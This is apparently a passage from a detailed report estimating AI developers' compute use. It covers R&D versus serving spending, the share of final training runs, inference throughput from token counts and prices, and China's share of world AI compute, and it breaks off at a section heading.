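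OpenAI's figures for early 2026 are less detailed. In the first quarter, it reported $3.5 billion for cost of revenue, mainly inference, and $8.6 billion for R&D, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). R&D was 71% of the combined total, but it includes salaries and other costs, so its share of compute was lower. In 2025, payments to Microsoft made up 55% of OpenAI's R&D expense. If compute was also 55% of R&D expense in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $4.7 billion on R&D compute, or 58% of its compute spending.

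That estimate implies a total of about $8.2 billion for the first quarter, which is consistent with OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion over the year. If spending grew smoothly at a rate that tripled it each year and totaled $50 billion for this one, the first quarter would have cost $7.9 billion.

The threefold rate comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the analysis found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Its spending rose almost sixfold in 2024, to $2.5 billion, but only 2.7-fold in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter spending at least matches the third quarter's, OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 will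 be no more than 1.7 times Anthropic's total for the year.

These growth rates measure spending, and the price of compute changed a great deal in 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half the quarter's bill. Suppose the short-term compute cost $4.50 per H100e-hour, the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, and the rest cost $1.10, the price implied by Anthropic's spending at the end of 2025. The short-term half of the bill would then have bought only about a fifth of the chip-hours. If Anthropic used all of this short-term compute, and no other, to serve customers, serving would have taken about half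 the bill but only a fifth of the chip-hours.

### From a serving bill to a number of chips

A bill for inference converts to an average number of chips like this:

average H100e = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

For Anthropic in 2025, a price of about $1.40 reconciles the $6.8 billion bill with Epoch AI's estimates of the company's fleet at the start and end of the year, if the fleet grew smoothly. At that price, the $2.7 billion for inference paid for:

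$2.7 billion ÷ ($1.40 × 8,760) ≈ 220,000 H100e

The same formula gives about 330,000 H100e for R&D. Both figures are averages for a year in which the fleet grew more than fivefold, so they are a poor guide to December's figures. The result is also inversely proportional to the price. At $1.95, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid at the end of 2024, the serving fleet would be 160,000 H100e, and at $1.10 it would be 280,000.

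### Final training runs within R&D

In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. They counted a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

A company pays for training months before it releases the model. The analysis therefore matches each period of spending with the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later:

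| Developer | Spending period | Releases counted | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

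For most models, Denain and Wu started with Epoch AI's estimate of training compute and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These cost estimates use the H800's 16-bit peak, unless a developer said it trained with 8-bit numbers, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With pretraining utilization (15% to 35%) and price at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, 10^24 FLOP costs $2.6 million. The cost ranges from $1.2 million at the highest utilization and lowest price to $5.6 million at the lowest utilization and highest price.

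DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, so the formula can be checked against them. The middle values give a cost of $8.6 million for the model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same hourly price, the reported chip-hours cost $5.9 million. The formula's estimate is almost 50% too high because DeepSeek used its chips more efficiently than the middle value for efficiency implies.

Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 rounds to estimate how these uncertainties affect the final share. In each round, they drew a utilization rate, a price and, for models without a firm estimate, an amount of training compute. They applied the same utilization rate and price to all the models because they regard both as largely market conditions at the time. An error in the price therefore raises or lowers every model's cost together instead of averaging out, which widens the resulting interval.

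### How much rests on a few models

The estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's hardware than about the number of operations used to train it, so it estimated the cost by multiplying a cluster size of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, four-fifths of the cost of all OpenAI's final runs. GPT-4.5's share of R&D spending would be 2.6% if every input were at its low end and 24% if every input were at its high end. Those extremes are unlikely, but the 9.6% estimate is clearly not precise to the nearest percentage point.

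RL takes up a small and very uncertain share of OpenAI's total compute. For o1, o3 and related reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the added training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

At MiniMax, the uncertainty is in the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. Denain and Wu estimate that cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Adding Hailuo 02 back would give a share of 16% at the low end of its cost interval and 48% at the high end.

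The 12.2% is a lower bound on the training share for MiniMax's other models, because it excludes the cost of training Hailuo but includes Hailuo's experiments in the R&D total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of R&D compute, the training share for the other models would be about 18%.

The spending totals for both Chinese companies are also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's separate breakdown. It lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for those three quarters plus the one before. One of these figures probably has the wrong dates. If the earlier quarter cost as much as the average of the other three, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 17%. For Z.ai, the two sources together imply spending of only $33 million in the second half of 2024 and $183 million in the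 next six months, a more than fivefold increase unless the figures cover different costs. If the earlier spending is underestimated, Z.ai's true share is below 12.3%. Z.ai's disclosed figure excludes computing on hardware it owns, which also suggests a lower share.

The shares also measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments tend to perform fewer operations per dollar because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs performed twice as many operations per dollar as experiments, they would account for 18% of operations at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. Final runs would still be a minority at all three companies, as they would under most of these corrections, though the ranking of the companies may change.

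### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A developer at the frontier has many plausible research directions and has to run experiments to find out which ones work. Its followers can read its publications, hear rumors, study the finished model's behavior or train on its output. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide what to try. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs. If so, a follower with much less compute could stay close in capability, and a compute lead would be weaker evidence of a capability lead.

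MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. There is also direct evidence that MiniMax learned from a leader. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model, Claude, to train its own. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, although Z.ai was also a follower. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which might mean that Z.ai trained on Claude's output too. Denain and Wu give this little weight, since the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

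MiniMax's apparent support for the hypothesis comes largely from Hailuo, its video model. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's central estimate is almost the same as Z.ai's, and its 90% interval includes OpenAI's 9.6%. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to whether they lead or follow. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, and its figures are for 2024, when heavy use of RL was only beginning.

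The share of R&D compute used for final runs may be the wrong quantity to test. Training on a leader's output can reduce the compute a follower needs for both experiments and the final run. If both fall by half, the share stays the same even though the follower has halved its total. A better test would compare the total R&D compute that a leader and a follower needed to reach the same level of capability, but nobody has published such a comparison for these companies.

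Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would go public and disclose the missing data. Anthropic's filing has since provided a split between R&D and serving. Extending the comparison to Anthropic would also require an estimate of each Claude model's training compute, and Epoch AI's table of notable models has no estimate for Claude Opus 4.

### Where the categories blur

Developers make synthetic data by running a finished or nearly finished model, so the chips run inference while the company records the cost as research. Whether to count this compute as part of a final run is partly a matter of choice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was a released model and also helped to write the examples that DeepSeek used to train R1. Final runs account for 97% of the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the project if R1-Zero counts as a separate model, but only 28% if it counts as preparation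 for R1.

One company's serving compute can also produce another company's synthetic training data. When MiniMax collected answers from Claude to train on, Anthropic's chips generated them, and the work looked like serving a customer. Anthropic's serving compute therefore included some of the work behind a rival's training, and MiniMax's R&D compute understated the compute behind its models by that amount.

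Internal use of AI agents is a newer problem because it is done for R&D but uses the same kind of computing that OpenAI sells to customers. A coding agent, for example, runs a finished model to write and test code. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. It valued this usage at the prices outside customers pay. At OpenAI's first-quarter gross margin of 39%, usage priced at $100 would cost the company about $61. Monthly doubling cannot last long, since it would multiply usage by about 4,000 in a year, but a few more doublings could shift a noticeable amount of compute between R&D and serving.

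The cost of RL rollouts is also hard to assign when a developer generates them at quiet times on chips that it needs for customers at busy times. The developer could split the cost of the chips between research and serving by hours of use, or count it all as serving, since it would have paid for the chips anyway.

Rollouts run on idle serving chips could use a large amount of compute. Suppose a third of Anthropic's 220,000 serving H100-equivalents were idle on average in 2025, and Anthropic ran rollouts on them while recording the cost of all the chips as serving. At 5% of peak 16-bit throughput, the rollouts would have used about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP over the year, several times Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. None of this would have appeared in reported R&D compute spending.

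## Estimating serving compute from token counts and token prices

Few developers publish accounts detailed enough to separate serving from research, but more announce how many tokens they process, and almost all publish prices. An analyst can estimate the number of chips used for serving by dividing the tokens processed per hour by the number one chip handles per hour. A price puts an upper bound on the chip time used per token, as long as the seller isn't losing money. Both methods depend on how much compute a token takes, which can differ more than tenfold between requests to the same model.

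### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and saves intermediate results for each one in the KV cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the saved results at every step so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the timing for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Chips can do arithmetic and load data from memory at the same time, so each stage takes about as long as the slower of the two:

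time ≈ the larger of arithmetic time and memory time

The rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to read one 8,000-token prompt. It also has to load the model's weights from memory, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, but one load serves every prompt in a batch. For a batch of 100 prompts, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the memory work still takes about 1. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill.

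Memory speed limits decoding, because for every new token the rack has to load the weights again, along with each user's saved results, but does only one token's worth of arithmetic per user. When everyone in a batch gets a 1,000-token answer, loading the weights 1,000 times takes about 870 milliseconds, and loading the saved results adds 0.5 milliseconds per user.

Larger batches spread the time spent loading the weights over more users. The rack spends about 9.2 milliseconds on each answer with 100 users and 1.6 with 800. If the rack processes new prompts while it generates other answers, the gains stop at around 870 users, because at that point the arithmetic takes as long as loading the weights. A developer with few customers may never fill such a batch, so serving the same model can cost it much more per token.

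Batch size matters especially for models like Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Different users' tokens use different experts, so a large batch loads nearly all the weights even though each token uses only a small part. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, and DeepSeek spreads one copy of the model over 144 chips for decoding. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that adding machines to such a setup raises the output of each machine as well as the total.

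Long prompts are expensive to serve for two reasons. The model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for this step grows with the square of the prompt's length. The results saved for earlier tokens also take up more memory, and the chips have to load them for every token of the answer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the cost of this loading for Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips load 36 gigabytes of saved results for each new token. At $2 per H100-hour, the loading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its saved results to about a sixth of that size, but this requires extra arithmetic.

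If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, as the next turn of a conversation does, the developer can reuse the results saved from the earlier request and skip most of the prefill work. This is called prompt caching. Decoding still has to load the saved results.

Developers have other ways to get more tokens from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. SemiAnalysis reports that software work by AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips within 26 days of the model's release, though its initial speed on those chips was very poor.

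### How much text the world's Blackwell chips could write

Calculations from chip specifications alone overestimate serving speed. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture as K2.6, and found that without corrections the model overestimated speed fivefold on average. The error was smaller for the runs with the highest throughput.

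Epoch AI then fitted three corrections: chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The low 30% figure also covers time spent moving data between chips, which the model doesn't treat separately. With these corrections, the estimated output of a GB200 rack reading 8,000-token prompts falls from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

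Epoch AI scaled this up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 1.9 million and 1.5 million respectively. Each request gets a 1,000-token answer, and each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. The second column below is Epoch AI's result. The other two convert it to H100-equivalents, counting every chip as 2.53 H100e, for a total of 8.6 million:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per H100e-hour | Input and output tokens per H100e-hour |
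|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 8.4 million | 75 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.5 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.21 million | 27 million |

Going from the shortest prompts to the longest cuts output tokens by a factor of 40 but total tokens by a factor of less than 3, because the longer requests contain much more input. Uncertainty about prompt length therefore affects a compute estimate less if it is based on total tokens than if it is based on output tokens alone.

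The last row is probably too low for coding agents, which are the main users of such long prompts. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but SemiAnalysis reports that agents reuse most of each prompt from one step to the next. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* describes tests that replay coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache. With this reuse, the number of tokens a chip can handle also depends on how quickly the system can find and move the cached results.

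### From Google's token count to chips

Google has said that it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes both input and output. If so, 8,000-token prompts would mean about 130 million output tokens per second, and 128,000-token prompts about 9 million. The number of chips follows from the table above:

| What the 1.2 billion tokens are | 8,000-token prompts | 128,000-token prompts |
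|---|---|---|
| Input and output together | 57,000 H100e | 160,000 H100e |
| Output only | 520,000 H100e | 21 million H100e |

The last figure slightly exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the world's total high-end AI compute, so Google can't have been generating 1.2 billion tokens per second in response to such long prompts with a model of this size. Under Epoch AI's reading, the top row is 4% to 10% of the central estimate for Google DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025.

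Google's serving fleet could be several times larger. If its chips ran at half the speed used in Epoch AI's model and were idle half the time, it would need 230,000 to 640,000 H100e. But Google uses its own chips, and many of its tokens probably come from short search summaries written by models smaller than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the number.

The same conversion gives an implausibly low result for the whole world. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. That would take only 240,000 to 670,000 H100e. Yet if OpenAI used half of its chips for serving at the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was serving with 870,000 H100e. Serving takes more chips than the conversion implies because developers need spare chips for busy hours, run many models on older hardware, and offer some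 models that are larger than Kimi K2.6. Exponential View may also have missed some tokens. A conversion that assumes well-tuned chips working at full load gives roughly the minimum number of chips, and the real number can be several times higher.

Internal use looks small by this measure. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming 25,000-token prompts, that would require about 1,300 H100e, around 0.1% of the estimated compute of Meta's AI lab. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would hardly change an estimate of the lab's total compute.

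Growth in tokens is also a poor measure of growth in serving compute. Epoch AI found that Google's and the world's token totals were both growing about tenfold a year, but it didn't know how much of the growth came from small models. Chips are getting better at running AI models, too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

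More recent figures from Google cover only part of its traffic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that customers using Google's models through its programming interface (API) were sending and receiving nearly 32 billion tokens per minute, up 40% in three months. That is about 530 million per second, or 25,000 to 71,000 H100e by the same method. At that growth rate, API traffic would rise 3.8-fold in a year. Subtracting the API figure from the earlier total wouldn't give Google's other traffic, because the two figures come from different dates.

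### DeepSeek's account of its own service

DeepSeek has published the best evidence of how many tokens chips process in a real service. For 24 hours in late February 2025, it reported the tokens and the chips behind all its V3 and R1 traffic, including its website, app and API:

| | Reported for 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| of which cached | 342 billion (56%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
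| Average number of H800 chips | 1,814 |
| Chip-hours | 43,536 |
| Average speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |

Dividing output tokens by chip-hours gives 3.9 million per chip-hour. Including input tokens raises the rate to 17.8 million, or to 10.0 million if cached input is excluded. Each H800 counts as 1 H100e.

DeepSeek uses separate groups of chips for reading input and writing output. A machine with eight chips reads 73,700 tokens per second, including cached ones, or writes 14,800. At those speeds, the day's input would take 18,300 chip-hours and its output 25,200. The sum almost exactly matches the reported total. Output was 22% of the tokens but took 58% of the chip time.

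At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, processing the 434 billion tokens that DeepSeek didn't get from its cache took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting attention. That is 10% of what the chips could have done over the day at their 8-bit peak. Prefill reached about 15% of peak and decoding about 7%.

Outside engineers have come close to these speeds. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s with open-source software. With 2,000-token prompts, an eight-chip machine processed 52,300 input tokens per second or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. The output speed was about five times what the same hardware achieved when the model was divided up in a simpler way. It was also higher than DeepSeek's own 14,800, but DeepSeek's users had longer conversations, with an average of 4,989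 tokens of context behind each new token.

SGLang Team also compared DeepSeek's live service with the company's published performance tests. In the tests, a machine read 62,700 uncached tokens per second, nearly twice the 32,200 in live use. Writing was only about 25% faster in the tests. Real requests arrive unevenly and vary in length, so estimates based on benchmarks need a correction even when the benchmarks are accurate.

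### Comparing the conversion factors

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a much lower rate, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, to estimate China's demand for compute. The article doesn't specify whether this counts input tokens, output tokens or both. It applies the rate to OpenAI's largest business customers. About 200 of them each use more than 1 trillion tokens a year, and 9,000 each use more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would take 41,000 H100e at this rate, or 1,900 at DeepSeek's rate of 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour.

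Comparing these sources fairly requires the same mix of input and output. Suppose DeepSeek's chips handled Epoch AI's shorter request, an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, with nothing cached. Each chip read about 4,030 uncached tokens per second or wrote 1,850, so one request would take:

8,000 ÷ 4,030 + 1,000 ÷ 1,850 ≈ 2.5 chip-seconds

| Source | Output tokens per H100e-hour | Input and output tokens per H100e-hour |
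|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 8,000-token prompts | 8.4 million | 75 million |
| DeepSeek, same requests | 1.4 million | 13 million |
| DeepSeek, actual requests | 3.9 million | 17.8 million |
| ChinaTalk | 0.8 million if it means output | 0.8 million if it means both |

On matching requests, Epoch AI's figure is about six times DeepSeek's. Most of that gap has an explanation:

- A GB200 can do arithmetic with 4-bit numbers twice as fast as with 8-bit numbers. The H800 has no such mode, and H100e counts only 8-bit speed. That accounts for a factor of 2.
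- DeepSeek's live service was slower than its performance tests. For this mix of tokens, that accounts for about 1.7.
- Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion, which accounts for about 1.2.

Together these account for a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of 1.5 could easily come from speculative decoding, faster connections within Nvidia's newer racks and another year of software improvements. In the other direction, DeepSeek's users got their answers more slowly than Epoch AI requires, which should have made them cheaper to serve.

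ChinaTalk's rate is harder to explain. It is about a fifth of DeepSeek's if it covers only output tokens and less than a twentieth if it covers all tokens. Idle chips don't explain the gap, because ChinaTalk corrects for them separately by dividing by 55%. A larger model would lower the rate, but if the work per token is proportional to active parameters, the model would need about 180 billion active parameters to account for the gap in the first case and 820 billion in the second.

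The second case seems unlikely. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on its GPT models and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. GPT-5.5 output is priced at $30 per million tokens and Kimi K2.6 output at $4, so by those guesses GPT-5.5 costs about four times as much to serve, far less than the 22-fold difference that the second case requires. ChinaTalk's rate is therefore probably several times too low for total tokens, and any chip count calculated from it is probably several times too high.

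Some of the difficulty comes from differences in which tokens people count. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes cached input in its measure of throughput. Counting DeepSeek's day that way raises the measured speed by nearly 80%, even though the chips do no more work. Anyone applying a published rate to a token total should first check that both count the same kinds of tokens.

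### From a price to a limit on chip time

Prices offer another way to estimate compute, because a company that sells tokens has to pay for the chips that process them. If it doesn't sell below cost:

chip-hours per million tokens ≤ price per million tokens ÷ rental cost per chip-hour

At $3 per million tokens and $2 per chip-hour, a seller can use at most 1.5 chip-hours per million tokens without losing money on chips, so each chip has to process at least 670,000 tokens per hour. ChinaTalk's rate is close to this limit. A company would match that rate exactly if it charged $2.50 per million tokens and spent all of that revenue on chips.

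DeepSeek's disclosure is a good test of the formula. At R1's prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, enough to pfor 281,000 chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek used 43,536, so the upper limit holds but is 6.5 times the true figure. DeepSeek expressed the same gap as a theoretical profit of 545% over cost. Capital Brief notes that these costs leave out research and training, which helps here because the estimate covers only serving chips.

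Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. An outsider who multiplied all the tokens by the posted R1 prices would therefore have overestimated both revenue and chip time.

The first problem is often that the analyst doesn't know what a company's contracts charge for renting chips. The same $3 price covers 2.7 chip-hours at the $1.10 per H100e-hour implied by Anthropic's 2025 spending, but 0.67 at the $4.50 in Google's deal with SpaceX, so the estimate starts with a fourfold uncertainty.

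Margins also differ between companies and change quickly. In early 2026, a limit calculated from revenue would have been more than five times Anthropic's actual serving cost but about 1.6 times OpenAI's. Using revenue to compare the two companies' serving compute would therefore have overstated Anthropic's relative to OpenAI's by a factor of more than three.

The limit can also be too low. Free users pay nothing, so the formula gives a limit of zero chips for their tokens, even though another part of the business may be paying for them. A $200 monthly subscription covers 100 chip-hours at $2 each. Heavy subscribers can use more than that, up to the company's usage caps, and lighter users' fees cover the excess. Discounts for large customers make a limit based on the published price higher than it needs to be, but still valid.

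### Cached input and hidden reasoning

A model usually has several prices. R1's were $2.19 per million tokens for output, $0.55 for new input and $0.14 for cached input. The formula works only if each type of token is counted at its own price, and outsiders rarely know the mix of types.

For coding agents, the average price per token can be far below the output price. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens per day. Assuming 25 input tokens for every output token, with 80% of the input cached, it calculates that $300 would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Including input, the total is 650 million tokens, at an average of $0.46 per million. Using the output price of $4 per million for all of them would make the limit on chip time nearly nine times too high.

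Two of Epoch AI's estimates also conflict in the Kimi example. In its capacity model, those 650 million tokens would take about 10 H100e-hours even with nothing cached, so the customer would be paying $30 per H100e-hour. That is hard to reconcile with the guess that Moonshot sells the model at close to cost. Either Moonshot earns a large margin, or its chips process far fewer tokens than the capacity model allows. The second explanation would fit the evidence that a conversion based on well-tuned chips underestimates the serving fleet, but Moonshot has not published enough to show which is correct.

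Hidden reasoning tokens complicate the estimate. Suppose a model generates nine hidden reasoning tokens for every visible token. If the customer pays for all ten, a limit of 1.5 chip-hours per million paid tokens becomes 15 per million visible tokens. If the company charges only for visible tokens, the same $3 has to cover ten million generated tokens, and the limit falls to 0.15 chip-hours per million generated tokens. In both cases, counting only visible tokens would miss 90% of the output.

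### What competing hosts add

The margin problem is smaller for open-weight models. Any company can sell access to one, so hosts compete on price and can't easily charge far above cost. Erdil compared the prices of hosted Llama 3 models with his own estimates of what it cost to run them, and found that hosts charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

A limit on the host's markup turns the upper limit on compute into a range. A leading host charged $0.90 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B. At $2 per chip-hour, serving a million tokens took at most 0.45 chip-hours. If the host charged less than twice its cost, serving them took at least 0.22 chip-hours. This range is far more precise than any estimate from a closed model's price alone.

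Comparing estimated serving cost with token price can also show how much a developer charges above cost for its own model. The SGLang Team estimated that its setup generated output for $0.20 per million tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. That figure somewhat understates the full cost because it covers only the chips that generate answers. It excludes idle time, staff and the chips that process prompts.

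To apply a host's costs to a closed model, we need to know the closed model's size. Even for the same model, costs depend heavily on how the host runs it. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates a cost of $6.54 per million tokens with 16-bit weights and no speculative decoding, and $1.31 with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding. One competent host could therefore use five times as much chip time as another, although competition should eventually eliminate the more expensive setup, which is also slower.

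These prices quickly become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A smaller model may deliver the same performance for much less money, so a year-old price is a poor guide to how many chips a similar service uses today.

### What output speed adds

Anyone with an account can measure how fast a model writes. Erdil finds that, for models that use all their parameters for every token, the speed falls roughly with the square root of the model's size:

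speed ∝ 1 / √(number of parameters)

Larger models take longer to load, and they have more layers, so the chips exchange results more times for each token. The rule fits hosted models well. Hosts ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. Both predictions were close to the speeds of the leading services.

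Estimating a model's size from its speed is riskier, because any error in the speed is squared. Speculative decoding can double the speed, which would make a model look a quarter of its true size. Mixture-of-experts models also don't follow the simple rule, since total and active parameters affect their speed differently.

Developers also choose how fast to serve a model. Splitting it over more chips and using smaller batches makes it generate tokens faster but uses more chip time per token. Erdil calculates that serving DeepSeek-V3 efficiently at 116 tokens per second costs $1.10 per million output tokens, or 0.55 chip-hours. DeepSeek's own service generated 20 to 22 tokens per second and used about 0.15 chip-hours per million. The faster service would be more than five times as fast and use nearly four times as much chip time per token.

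Speed and price together are more informative than either one alone. If two hosts charge the same for the same model and one is much faster, the faster one probably has better software, newer chips or a thinner margin. A slow, expensive model is more likely to be large. However, Epoch AI's spot checks found that GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens per second and Kimi K2.6 about 35, even though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. OpenAI may have used more chips, better software or both to reach a similar speed, and the price difference between the two models might reflect size or margin.

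### What a price cannot show

The number of tokens a company sells can't be calculated from its price per token alone. At $3 per million tokens, the limit is 1.5 chip-hours per million, whether the company sells a million tokens or a quadrillion. Dividing revenue by the average price would give the volume, but that average depends on the mix of subscriptions, discounts and cached input, which companies don't publish.

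Prices also don't reveal how much reinforcement learning a developer does, because nobody buys rollouts and so they appear in neither sales nor revenue. The price of a fast answer is also a poor guide to the cost of a rollout. No customer is waiting for the rollout, so the developer can use large batches, which lower the cost per token.

DeepSeek's disclosure shows how much training could fit alongside an ordinary service. The company says it uses fewer chips for serving at night and gives the rest to research and training. Serving took 2,224 chips at the busiest time of day and 1,814 on average. If the difference between the two was available for other work, it came to about 9,800 chip-hours a day. R1-Zero's RL run took 101,000 chip-hours, so DeepSeek could have repeated it on those chips alone in a little over ten days, without changing its token count or prices.

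## Estimating a country's compute: the case of China

Chinese developers get computing power from four sources: Nvidia and AMD chips that US export rules allow, chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, smuggled chips, and chips rented in other countries. Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mainly because analysts count different combinations of these sources.

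### Owned, located in China, or available for use

"China's compute" can mean the chips that Chinese firms own, the chips inside China, or all the chips that Chinese firms can use. For example, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the US cloud company Oracle. Those chips count as Malaysia's by location but China's by use. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen counts as China's under any definition, but sales records list it under whichever foreign company first bought it.

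Epoch AI publishes separate explorers for chip sales, chip owners and chip imports. The sales explorer, *AI Chip Sales*, gives the world total. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of 2, and it does not subtract chips that have worn out.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides those sales among buyers and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies. The five biggest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70%, and Google held about a quarter of the total. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. It also leaves out chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, because the sales data don't cover them.

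Epoch AI's imports explorer, launched in October 2026, uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself.

ChinaTalk's supply count from spring 2026, which also includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. ChinaTalk calls this about an eighth of the world's compute, but by these figures it is 14%, or about a seventh.

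Adding up ChinaTalk's components one at a time shows why the three shares differ:

| Chips counted | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Adding other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14.2% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's ownership share, and the third is close to its customs-based share. They agree partly because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. The customs figure also includes chips from 2026. Still, the estimates conflict much less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

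Rented chips add to the compute Chinese firms can use and reduce what is left for everyone else, so they affect a comparison with the US twice. The five big US owners have about 12 times as many H100e as the first row gives China. If Chinese firms rented all 1.03 million of their foreign H100e from those five companies, the ratio of usable compute would fall to 4.6.

### Legal imports

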